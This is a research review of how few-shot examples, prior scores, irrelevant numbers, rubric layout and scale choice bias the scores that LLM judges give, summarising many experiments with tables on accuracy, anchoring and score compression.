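Li and colleagues began their study after a single 4-point example changed the scores of unrelated responses. They do not report the size or direction of the change. Their main experiment did not test this effect, because each reference answered the same question as the response being scored.

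Lail and Markham, from Composo AI, came closer to testing it. They used 1,753 queries from RewardBench 2, a set of test questions for judges, each with one good response and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off, scored each response on its own, from 1 to 10. They counted the judge as right on a query only if the good response scored higher than all three worse ones.

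In some conditions, the prompt also contained a worked example, which was a response to another query with its score out of 10. Lail and Markham drew the example at random, either from the same category of questions (such as mathematics or safety) or from a different category as a control.

| Example in the prompt | Accuracy with one call | Accuracy with the average of eight calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
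| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad response | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Response from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one call, every kind of example did slightly better than none. The bad response gave the largest gain, 2.1 points, and Lail and Markham suggest that judges may find it easier to distinguish a response from a bad example than to match it to a good one. But the 95% confidence interval for accuracy without an example is also plus or minus 2.1 points, so the gain may be due to chance. Comparing conditions on nearly the same queries is more precise than that interval implies, but gains of about one point could still easily be due to chance.

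The example's score also came from the judge itself. GPT-5.4 had scored the response once, and Lail and Markham copied that score into the prompt. The example could make the judge more consistent with that one score, but it could not give the judge a better standard. If GPT-5.4 scored responses two points too high, the example's score would normally be two points too high as well. An example scored by experts might improve the judge's standard.

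Averaging eight calls removed the example's advantage. Averaging eight independent calls divides the standard deviation of their random error by √8, or about 2.8, and averages tie much less often than single scores. The example would therefore add little to an average if it mainly made single scores less erratic or broke some ties. By contrast, adding one sentence about what mattered in the category, such as whether the mathematical steps were correct, raised accuracy by 3.0 points with one call and by 2.1 points with eight. With eight calls, accuracy was 83.6% with the sentence alone and 82.6% with both the sentence and a bad example.

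### Why choosing the best of four hides a level shift

Lail and Markham's results are about the order of the four responses, so they can't show whether the example made the judge more generous or stricter. Suppose an example shifts the scores of all four responses by the same amount:

| Response | No example | Example lowers scores by 2 | Example raises scores by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good response | 9 | 7 | 10 |
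| Second response | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Third response | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Fourth response | 3 | 1 | 5 |

When the scores fall by 2, the good response still wins, so accuracy doesn't change. A shift affects accuracy only if it pushes scores past the end of the scale. In the last column, the first two responses would have scored 11 and 10, but the scale stops at 10, so they tie and the judge gets the query wrong. If accuracy is similar with and without an example, the scores may still have shifted by a point or more, or not at all. You need the average scores to measure the shift, and scores from people to tell whether it is an improvement.

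### Examples that people scored

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on about 500 sentences that people had rated for toxicity and a similar number rated for sentiment (how positive or negative a sentence is). The ratings ran from 1 to 7.

The shortest prompt contained only an instruction and the scale. A longer one added more detailed instructions and three examples with scores based on human ratings. The longest also described each level, listed scoring principles and steps, and included more examples. The table shows the bias, which is how far the judges' average scores were from the human average, and the error, which is how far their score for a single sentence typically was from the human score. Both are averaged over all ten models and four numerical formats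 for the scale.

| Prompt | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: error | Sentiment: bias | Sentiment: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction and scale only | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| With three scored examples | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| With level descriptions and more examples | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The prompts barely affected sentiment scores, which were already close to people's. For toxicity, the three examples and their accompanying instructions reduced the error by only 0.04 points. The longest prompt reduced it by another 0.14, but the level descriptions, rather than the examples, could be the reason. One of the four formats, a scale from −3 to 3, caused much of the original bias. Judges that used it rated sentences as too toxic, perhaps because a zero in the middle seems to mean "neutral". Longer prompts reduced this problem.

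The same models, given the right answers in the prompt, also judged whether 600 answers to very difficult questions were correct. Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly changed with the length of the prompt, but the type of error did. With the shortest prompt, 81% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the longest, which included 14 worked examples, 52% were. A judge with average accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600, so its wrong acceptances would fall from about 17 to 11 and its wrong rejections would rise from about 4 to 10.

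Nine of the ten models became stricter in this way, but the examples may not be the reason. The longest prompt also told judges that a single critical error makes the whole response false, which would make most judges stricter without any examples. Vaugrante and Hagendorff wanted to compare whole prompt designs and did not separate the effect of this instruction from that of the examples. Their results do show that current models can make quite different errors at nearly the same accuracy, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the effect of a new set of examples.

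### When most of the examples are acceptable answers

The mix of correct and incorrect answers among a prompt's examples can also mislead a judge. If three of four examples are correct, the judge may expect most answers to be correct. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, using answers to questions about videos. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, which compared each answer with a reference and accepted or rejected it. Its prompt contained four worked examples, and the researchers varied how many were acceptances. In each condition, they compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks.

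| Examples in the prompt | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 acceptance, 3 rejections | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of each, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of each, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 acceptances, 1 rejection | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three acceptances among the examples, the judge accepted far more answers than people did. On NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. With three rejections, its acceptance rate stayed close to the human rate. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that unbalanced examples can inflate a benchmark score but not lower it, at least for the proportions they tried.

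The rise is large enough to take seriously, but the claim about direction depends on only one set of examples with mostly rejections. The set with mostly acceptances also covered a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference could not explain a jump of 20 or 30 points. That seems right, though something else about those four examples might explain it. They suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers and that the examples strengthened this tendency. This explanation doesn't fit the NExT-QA results very well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did.

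The choice of a single example also mattered. With one worked example in the prompt, the judge accepted between 53% and 71% of the answers on the full NExT-QA test, depending on which of five examples Ahmad and colleagues drew. This range probably overstates the effect on the judge, because the model that wrote the answers saw the same example and its answers may have changed too. But it shows the risk of testing only one example and attributing the result to the use of examples in general. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) describes a partial remedy. Each prompt contained one example article for each of four quality levels, and the researchers drew a new combination for every run. They had at most two articles per level, so an unrepresentative article could still affect half of the runs.

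### Sample essays and the order of examples

Essay scoring by a model is the closest parallel to human scoring with anchor papers. In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score the same 72 essays by learners of English, which experts had rated high, medium or low in equal numbers. Each prompt contained zero to three sample essays with scores of 4 (high), 3 (medium) or 2 (low). Yoshida tried every possible sequence of levels with three different sets of sample essays, for a total of 118 prompts and about 51,000 scores.

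The last example had the clearest effect. Yoshida's regression coefficients imply that ending the list with a high-scoring essay instead of a low-scoring one raised GPT-3.5's average score by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on the five-point scale, depending on the version. For the GPT-4 versions, the difference was less than 0.1 points. The regression controls for the number of examples at each level, so these estimates reflect the order of the examples rather than the mix.

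The mix of high- and low-scoring examples had smaller and less consistent effects. Adding more low-scoring examples slightly lowered the scores from one version of GPT-3.5 but slightly raised those from a later version. The results on these essays therefore do not support a general rule that scores move toward the most common label, and the large jump that Ahmad and colleagues found may depend on the yes-or-no format or on their small judge model.

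Examples did not always help the models agree with the experts. Two of the GPT-3.5 versions agreed more closely with the experts when given most sets of examples than when given none, and with the right examples they could outperform some versions of GPT-4. But the newest version of GPT-4 agreed with the experts best without examples. Yoshida therefore recommends testing each version separately. All six models are now old, and the smaller effects in GPT-4 suggest that the order of examples may matter even less in current models, but that is an extrapolation. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), which applies similar methods to interviews, still describes the results of essay scoring with prompts as moderate and below human agreement.

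### More examples, or closer ones

Using more examples might reduce the risk that the quirks of a single one mislead the judge. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret images, uses several scored examples in the judge's prompt because a single one led to repetitive scores. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found that GPT-4o evaluated better and more consistently when given more examples. Those examples were the model's own earlier evaluations, so the gain may come from something like averaging over many calls. Such examples could correct random errors but probably not a standard that was too generous from the start.

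The examples' similarity to the item being scored may matter as well as their number. According to *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), McKechnie and colleagues compared seven ways to choose examples for a judge that decides whether a document is relevant to a search query, and using many examples from the same query was the most reliable. They tested only one small Llama model, but the result fits the large benefit of reference answers to the same question. This approach takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge several documents for every new query before the model can start. *LLMs as Assessors* calls this impractical for a large collection of queries and uses examples from other queries instead.

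## Does a number alone move a model judge?

Li and colleagues' reference answers pair each score with a text, so they can't show the effect of a score alone. But some prompts contain a score without the text that received it. For example, a developer might have a judge score a draft after each revision until it passes. If the last score stays in the prompt for the next round, the judge sees that number without the earlier draft.

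### A random score from an earlier round

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with eight judges. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 decent but not outstanding texts, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

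The judges scored the same texts with three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99. They kept it below the pass mark because an accepted text would not come back for revision. Each judge tried to score each text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures, and 185,271 of the 192,000 attempts produced a valid score.

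The table shows how the third version changed the results compared with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% confidence interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
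| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave reliably lower scores, although the drop was less than a tenth of a point for two of them. Claude's interval is wide because its drop varied a lot from text to text. Code review scores fell least, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three categories.

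Many texts scored close to 5 without the extra information, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. This can't explain the whole effect, because scores also fell when the average without the extra information was between 3.0 and 4.5. Of the 60 combinations of judge and text in that range, the score fell in 50, and the average change was −0.23.

A text that deserves a 4.2 deserves it regardless of how an earlier draft scored, and the judges had both the text and a rubric to apply to it. A low earlier score might still be a fair reason to expect weak work, since the judges had no information that the earlier scores were random.

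The drop also can't be attributed to the number alone, because the attempt count appeared with it. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed a prompt with the same layout but an irrelevant number in place of the score.

### Does it matter how low the number is?

If the judge moves its score toward the earlier one, a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 would. If the judge reacts only to being shown an earlier judgment, the two should have the same effect.

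Before a language model writes each token (a small piece of text), it computes a probability for every possible token. Kapetanovic and colleagues recorded these probabilities just before GPT-4.1 wrote the first digit of its score for one creative text on which the effect was strong. Without extra information, "5" had a probability of 93% and "4" had 7%. When the prompt included the attempt count and earlier score, the probability of "4" rose to almost 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

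This looks like a response to the presence of an earlier judgment. Part of the effect also seems to occur without a number, since average scores fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 with the full block.

But the first digit is a coarse measure. If the judge moved a fifth of the way from 5 toward the earlier score, it would give 4.2 after a 1.0 and about 4.8 after a 3.9, and both begin with a "4". The average of 4.36 shows that GPT-4.1 did use decimals, so the probe could have missed a shift like this.

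The researchers also tested three Llama models in the same way, and only the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, showed something similar. The change was slight, with its average score falling by 0.12 and the probability of a "4" falling from 99.5% to 97.7%. The block had almost no effect on the two larger models, so their results can't show whether its presence or its value matters more.

### Asking the judge to reason, or to ignore the number

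A second test of GPT-4.1, on one summary, gave different results. In it, Kapetanovic and colleagues compared two remedies. One was an instruction to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring. The other was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They reported the average score with the block, and the slope, which is how much the new score rose for each extra point in the earlier one. The two middle columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming a straight-line relationship.

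| Prompt | No earlier score | Earlier score of 1.0 | Earlier score of 3.9 | Average drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.42 | 4.20 | 0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.08 | 4.55 | 0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.05 | 4.03 | 0.46 |

With the standard prompt, the summary's score depended strongly on the size of the number. An earlier score of 1.0 lowered it by about 0.8 points, while a 3.9 barely lowered it, as expected if the number pulls the judge's score toward it. Step-by-step reasoning made the score depend even more on the number.

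The warning removed the slope, so a 1.0 and a 3.9 had the same effect on the judge's score, but the score still fell by almost half a point. This is better evidence than the first-digit probe that the mere presence of a number affects the score, because it uses the whole score. GPT-4.1 therefore seems capable of responding to a number's value or only to its presence, depending on the text and the instructions.

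Neither remedy reduced the average drop. Step-by-step reasoning increased it, mainly by raising the average score without the block. The average score with the block was 3.8 under both prompts. A developer who checked only the slope would have concluded that the warning worked.

The warning worked better on a different task. Infobip, the communications company where the researchers work, had 441 marketing messages that people had labeled as compliant, drifting from the rules, or prohibited. An older classifier had labeled 219 of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then classified those 219 with and without a wrong label presented as the earlier verdict.

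| Prompt | Accuracy without the label | Accuracy with the wrong label | Correct verdicts that changed to the wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

With the warning, the wrong label had no net effect on accuracy, although the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 5 percentage points. With the standard prompt, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and agreement with the wrong label rose by 7.3. GPT-4.1 evidently moved toward the particular label it saw, which the mere presence of an earlier verdict would not explain.

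The older classifier had mislabeled the other 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. With the warning, it corrected 29.7% without the old label and 22.5% with it, so the old label still prevented some corrections.

### What happens with a high number?

All the earlier scores in the main experiment were below the pass mark. A high one, such as 4.8, would be a useful test because it should raise a middling score if the judge is pulled toward the number, but lower it if the judge scores more harshly after seeing any earlier judgment.

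*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) tested whether a suggested score changes the score a model gives. Two Llama 3.1 models and Falcon3-10B reviewed 98 health research papers and scored them from 1 to 4. For each paper, the judges received every possible "guide score" in turn. The guide had a modest effect. Higher guide scores tended to go with higher final scores, with a correlation of 0.32, and the two matched exactly 31.9% of the time. A judge that ignored the guide and always gave a paper the same whole-number score would match it 25% of the time.

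When the guide score was the human experts' own score, the largest model's exact agreement with the experts rose from 64% to 84%. So a correct number can help, as a correct reference answer does, but only if someone already knows the right score. When the guide score corrected one that had been too low, the model also typically wrote more about the paper's strengths and less about its weaknesses in its new review. The number may have changed which strengths and weaknesses the model identified, or the model may have written the review to justify the number.

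A number has more influence when the prompt states it as a fact. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) had six models look for language errors in 123 short passages. Yang told them that each passage contained "exactly" a given number of errors, either two too many or two too few. That difference of four shifted the counts reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.3 to 3.7 errors. The counts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted by only about 0.2, but these models missed many errors regardless of the prompt.

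In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only a misspelling when it wasn't told how many errors there were. When told there were six, it reported the same misspelling and five errors that did not exist. As Yang points out, the models may simply have been following instructions. A judge that accepts an example's score may be doing the same.

### Newer models and questions without a known answer

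Most of the judges in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on factual estimates rather than grading. Before each of 50 questions, the model saw a number that the prompt described as random. It was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The effect is measured with an index:

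index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

The index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimates differ by the same ratio as the numbers. For a true value of 600, the numbers would be 900 and 400. Estimates of 660 and 600 would then give an index of ln(1.1) / ln(2.25), or about 0.12.

The average index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.95 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. However, a number should not shift a model's answer if the model can already answer the question correctly. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of the questions that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for those two models.

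*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows most clearly that knowledge matters. It used a similar index with gpt-oss-120b. The median was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the model almost repeated the number it was given. That may be sensible when the prompt contains no other information.

Grading an essay falls between these cases. The judge can read the essay, but it can't recall a correct score. A model's resistance on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that it will resist the influence of an earlier grade.

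Irrelevant numbers do shift the answers of fairly recent models on questions of judgment. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, management scenarios with and without an irrelevant number. The answers of all seven moved toward the number, by an average of 16% of the length of the answer scale, or about one point on a seven-point scale. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced it by about a tenth, but this could be chance because there were only five scenarios. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found that mentioning the total of two dice before a shoplifting case changed the average sentence implied by the answers of Jev, an AI decision model.

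In real grading, a model can also see earlier grades in the conversation together with the work they were given for. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 student reports either in separate sessions or one after another in the same session. The grades differed significantly between the two methods. The students' ranking also changed more between the methods than between repeated runs in separate sessions. The cause could be the other reports, their grades or just the length of the conversation.

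### Where in the network does the effect arise?

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal representation of every token. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to find the layers where a number affects the model's answer. They ran the model normally, ran it again with the input corrupted, and then restored the original internal values at one layer and one token at a time. If restoring a value brings back the original answer, that part of the network matters for producing it.

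They applied this to ten questions in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Before answering some of the questions, the model had to say whether the true value was higher or lower than a given number. The number and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the effect is shallow. The early layers may instead pass information about the number to later tokens, so that restoring the original token no longer makes a difference.

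Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that where anchoring pathways lie in the network depends on the model. They traced connections between parts of the network in versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the models answered 100 multiple-choice questions. The important connections were mostly in Llama's early layers but in Qwen's middle and later layers.

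Their experiment also had the kind of control that the study of earlier scores lacked. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on a number, and a matching prompt replaced the number with X's of the same length in tokens. Low numbers lowered the models' answers on average and high numbers raised them, so the number's value mattered, not just its presence. About two-thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high numbers.

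These findings may not explain how a number affects a model judge. Both teams studied Llama-3.1-8B, the one judge whose scores did not clearly change when Kapetanovic and colleagues added an earlier score. A number that affects a model's answer to a quiz question may therefore have little effect on the same model's grades.

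## Do examples make a model judge bunch its scores, or spread them?

An example can change a judge's average score and also how much of the scale the judge uses. Model judges often bunch their scores, which makes it harder to tell good answers from better ones. In the clearest test so far, examples from every level of the scale reduced the bunching, but much of it remained.

### Three kinds of bunching

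A judge may give the same score to a large share of answers. It may avoid both extremes, so that its scores have a smaller standard deviation (SD) than human raters' scores. Or it may give mostly high scores, so that answers of different quality tie. The table applies a measure of each pattern to invented scores for the same 100 answers. The SD ratio is the judge's SD divided by the human raters' SD, and the tie rate is the share of all pairs of answers that get the same score.

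| Who scored | Answers given 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | Share in commonest category | SD ratio | Tie rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human raters | 10 / 20 / 40 / 20 / 10 | 40% | 1.00 | 25% |
| Judge with a favorite score | 15 / 5 / 60 / 5 / 15 | 60% | 1.04 | 40% |
| Judge that avoids extremes | 0 / 30 / 40 / 30 / 0 | 40% | 0.71 | 33% |
| Judge that crowds the top | 0 / 5 / 10 / 25 / 60 | 60% | 0.79 | 43% |

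The SD ratio alone would not reveal the judge's favorite score, because that judge also gives more 1s and 5s than people do. The tie rate rises in all three cases, so it helps to check where on the scale the ties are. A fair SD ratio compares individual human scores with individual model scores, because averaging several raters or model calls usually narrows the spread.

Real judges show all three patterns. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score 2,284 of its own answers from 0 to 5, and it gave 78.9% of them a 5. A high share in one category is not in itself an error. Many of these answers probably deserved a 5, because the set included solutions to mathematics problems that the model usually gets right.

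In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a Gemma model avoided the extremes when it scored 12,100 essays by learners of English. It put 60.1% of them in the middle of three bands, compared with 54.3% in the official scores. The essays it put in the middle band included 42% of those officially scored low and 27% of those officially scored high.

Whether scores bunch or spread depends partly on the model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. The Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10, while the GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale.

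### When disagreement looks like compression

A common test for compression is to sort the answers by their human scores and see whether the judge scores the best ones too low and the worst ones too high. This can find compression where there is none. The slope, which is how much the judge's score rises on average for each extra point in the human score, depends on two things:

slope = r × (SD of judge's scores / SD of human scores)

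If the correlation r is 0.5 and the judge spreads its scores as widely as people do, the slope is still 0.5. An essay 200 points above the human average would get a score about 100 points above the judge's average. Part of this gap is regression to the mean. Some essays have high human scores because the rater was generous that time, and a good judge should score those lower.

This problem affects *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which tested 12 judges on 977 Brazilian exam essays scored from 0 to 1000. The judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. But the judges' scores had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, so Sunkavalli treats these gaps as upper limits on the compression.

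A better check uses two independent human raters. Sunkavalli sorted English-language school essays by the first rater's scores and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors had not influenced the sorting. On two of four essay sets, all 11 judges still compressed their scores. On the third there was no compression, and on the fourth the judges typically spread their scores more than the second rater did. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that compresses scores on one task will do so on another.

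### An audit of clock drawings

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for central tendency on a clinical scale. In the Clock Drawing Test, a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a scorer rates the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 597 drawings from a US study of older people. Human scorers had given each score to about 100 of these drawings, so a judge that used the scale as they did would have given each score about equally often.

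GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four. It came within one point of the human score 92% of the time, with an average error of 0.67 points. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a human score of 5. It gave a 5 to only 22 of those 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to just 3. GPT-5 made the same kinds of errors on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

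Any imperfect judge would show some of this compression, because a drawing that deserves a 5 can only be scored correctly or too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on drawings from the same US study, which faces the same limit. GPT-5 made errors toward the center on 34.0% of the drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. Their slopes differed by only about 0.05. GPT-5 seems to compress its scores more than the trained model does, but by much less than its errors on the 0s and 5s suggest.

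GPT-5 also gave 26 of its 5s to drawings that deserved a 4, and 22 to drawings that deserved a 5. It seems to have been unable to tell a 4 from a 5 by the human scorers' standard. The prompt's descriptions were little help, since a 4 was "reasonably accurate" and a 5 was an "accurate depiction of the clock task". Reluctance to use the top score, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret the result, doesn't explain it alone, because a reluctant judge should still give most of its 5s to the best drawings.

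If so, examples should help, and they did at the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored drawings to GPT-5's prompt, five for each level. In another version, they removed the clinical language in case it was making the model cautious.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error | 0s scored correctly | 5s scored correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
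| Without clinical language | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

With the examples, GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct 5s but only about six more correct 0s. Its errors across all 597 drawings fell by about 66 points in total. The additional correct 0s and 5s account for roughly 36 of those points if each had been off by one before. The rest came from other drawings, so the examples did more than lead GPT-5 to give more 5s. It still scored nearly half of the best drawings too low and most of the worst ones too high.

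The third row is harder to interpret. Removing the clinical language made the scores worse, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that this language is useful context. But the new prompt also dropped the standard prompt's instruction to use the study's own scoring criteria, and it added that the clock should show 11:10. A judge that starts checking the hands will find fewer perfect clocks, which could by itself explain the drop in 5s.

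### Examples at the ends, in the middle or at every level

Zhang and colleagues always showed examples from all six levels together, so their results can't show which levels mattered. Few experiments have tested this directly, but there are reasons to expect that the choice of levels matters. Very extreme examples pulled human ratings toward the middle on mixed standard scales, and reference answers worth 1 to 4 points pulled some model judges' scores toward the reference's score. A single middling example might therefore cause bunching too.

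*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* reports the closest test besides the audit. It compared prompts without examples to prompts with one example article at each of four levels. The examples tended to widen the range of scores, slightly for Qwen3 and a lot for Llama 4 Scout. The average score did not generally fall, even though the judges had never used the lowest score before and now saw an example of it.

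The wider range may not mean that the judges had learned the scale. Each article's score was an average of five calls, and the researchers suggest that changing the examples between calls may have spread the scores more than the examples' content did. Llama 4 Scout also sometimes mistakenly scored the four examples along with the article. Its results with examples were poor, so the wider spread did not help it rank the articles better.

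Two other experiments used prompts that could have tested this but did not report the spread of scores. Some of Yoshida's prompts included three sample essays of the same level, and the analysis covered average scores and agreement with experts. For two of the six models, agreement tended to be slightly better when the prompt had more medium-level essays, but agreement can improve without any change in spread. Lail and Markham used good and bad examples, but for these they reported only how often the judge picked the best response.

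### What the rubric's layout contributes

Some bunching may come from the order in which a rubric lists its levels. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six judges a five-level rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose all positions about equally often.

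On a 1-to-5 rubric, these habits would raise Gemma's scores and lower GPT-OSS-20B's. They would not explain why a judge avoids both extremes, because the three middle positions averaged about 19% each for both models. The habits also appeared with two, three and nine options, though for five of the six judges they were weakest with three or five.

Changing the order of the options changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging scores over several random orders reduces the problem. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders improved agreement with human scores about two-thirds as much as averaging over ten.

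A level description can also move a judge away from the number it gives most often. Kim and colleagues showed this with unusual scales. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini's most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5% of the answers. That is 80% of the way up the scale, whereas the 5 it usually gave on the ordinary scale is the maximum. The researchers then told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent response. Before this instruction, 64.8% of the scores on a set of mathematics problems differed by more than 10 percentage points from those on the ordinary scale. Afterward, only 3.2% did. On open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is less obvious what a perfect answer would be.

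The length of the scale seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human and average model scores with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one group is stricter or uses a narrower range.

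| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but its lead over 0 to 100 is tiny, and the best scale varied by task. On one set of open-ended questions, 0 to 10 gave the highest agreement, although each task had only 25 items. The students changed scales too, and they agreed with one another least on 0 to 10, so the models may not be the cause of the low figure for that scale. Because everyone could also use fractions, the experiment compares ranges of numbers and doesn't show that six whole-number scores are better than 101.

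A model judge can also bunch its scores on a long scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to chatbot prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Pairs of ordinary answers to the same prompt got the same score 66.5% of the time.

### What compression costs

Whether compression matters for comparing two AI systems depends on what happens to the noise. Suppose that both systems answer the same n questions and that a judge scores all the answers. Let δ be the average gap between the systems' scores and σ the standard deviation of the gap from question to question. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about this many questions:

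n = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

| What compression does | Gap δ | Standard deviation σ | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compression | 0.4 | 2.0 | 196 |
| Halves the gap, leaves the noise unchanged | 0.2 | 2.0 | 784 |
| Halves the gap and the noise | 0.2 | 1.0 | 196 |
| Halves the gap and part of the noise | 0.2 | 1.32 | 343 |

If the gap halves while the noise stays the same, the developer needs four times as many questions, but if both halve, the number needed doesn't change. The last row is probably the most realistic. It assumes that 3 of the original 4 units of variance (σ²) come from real differences between questions, since each system is better at some of them, and 1 unit comes from the judge's random variation. Compressing the scores by half divides the first part by four but may not reduce the second, which leaves 0.75 + 1, or 1.75.

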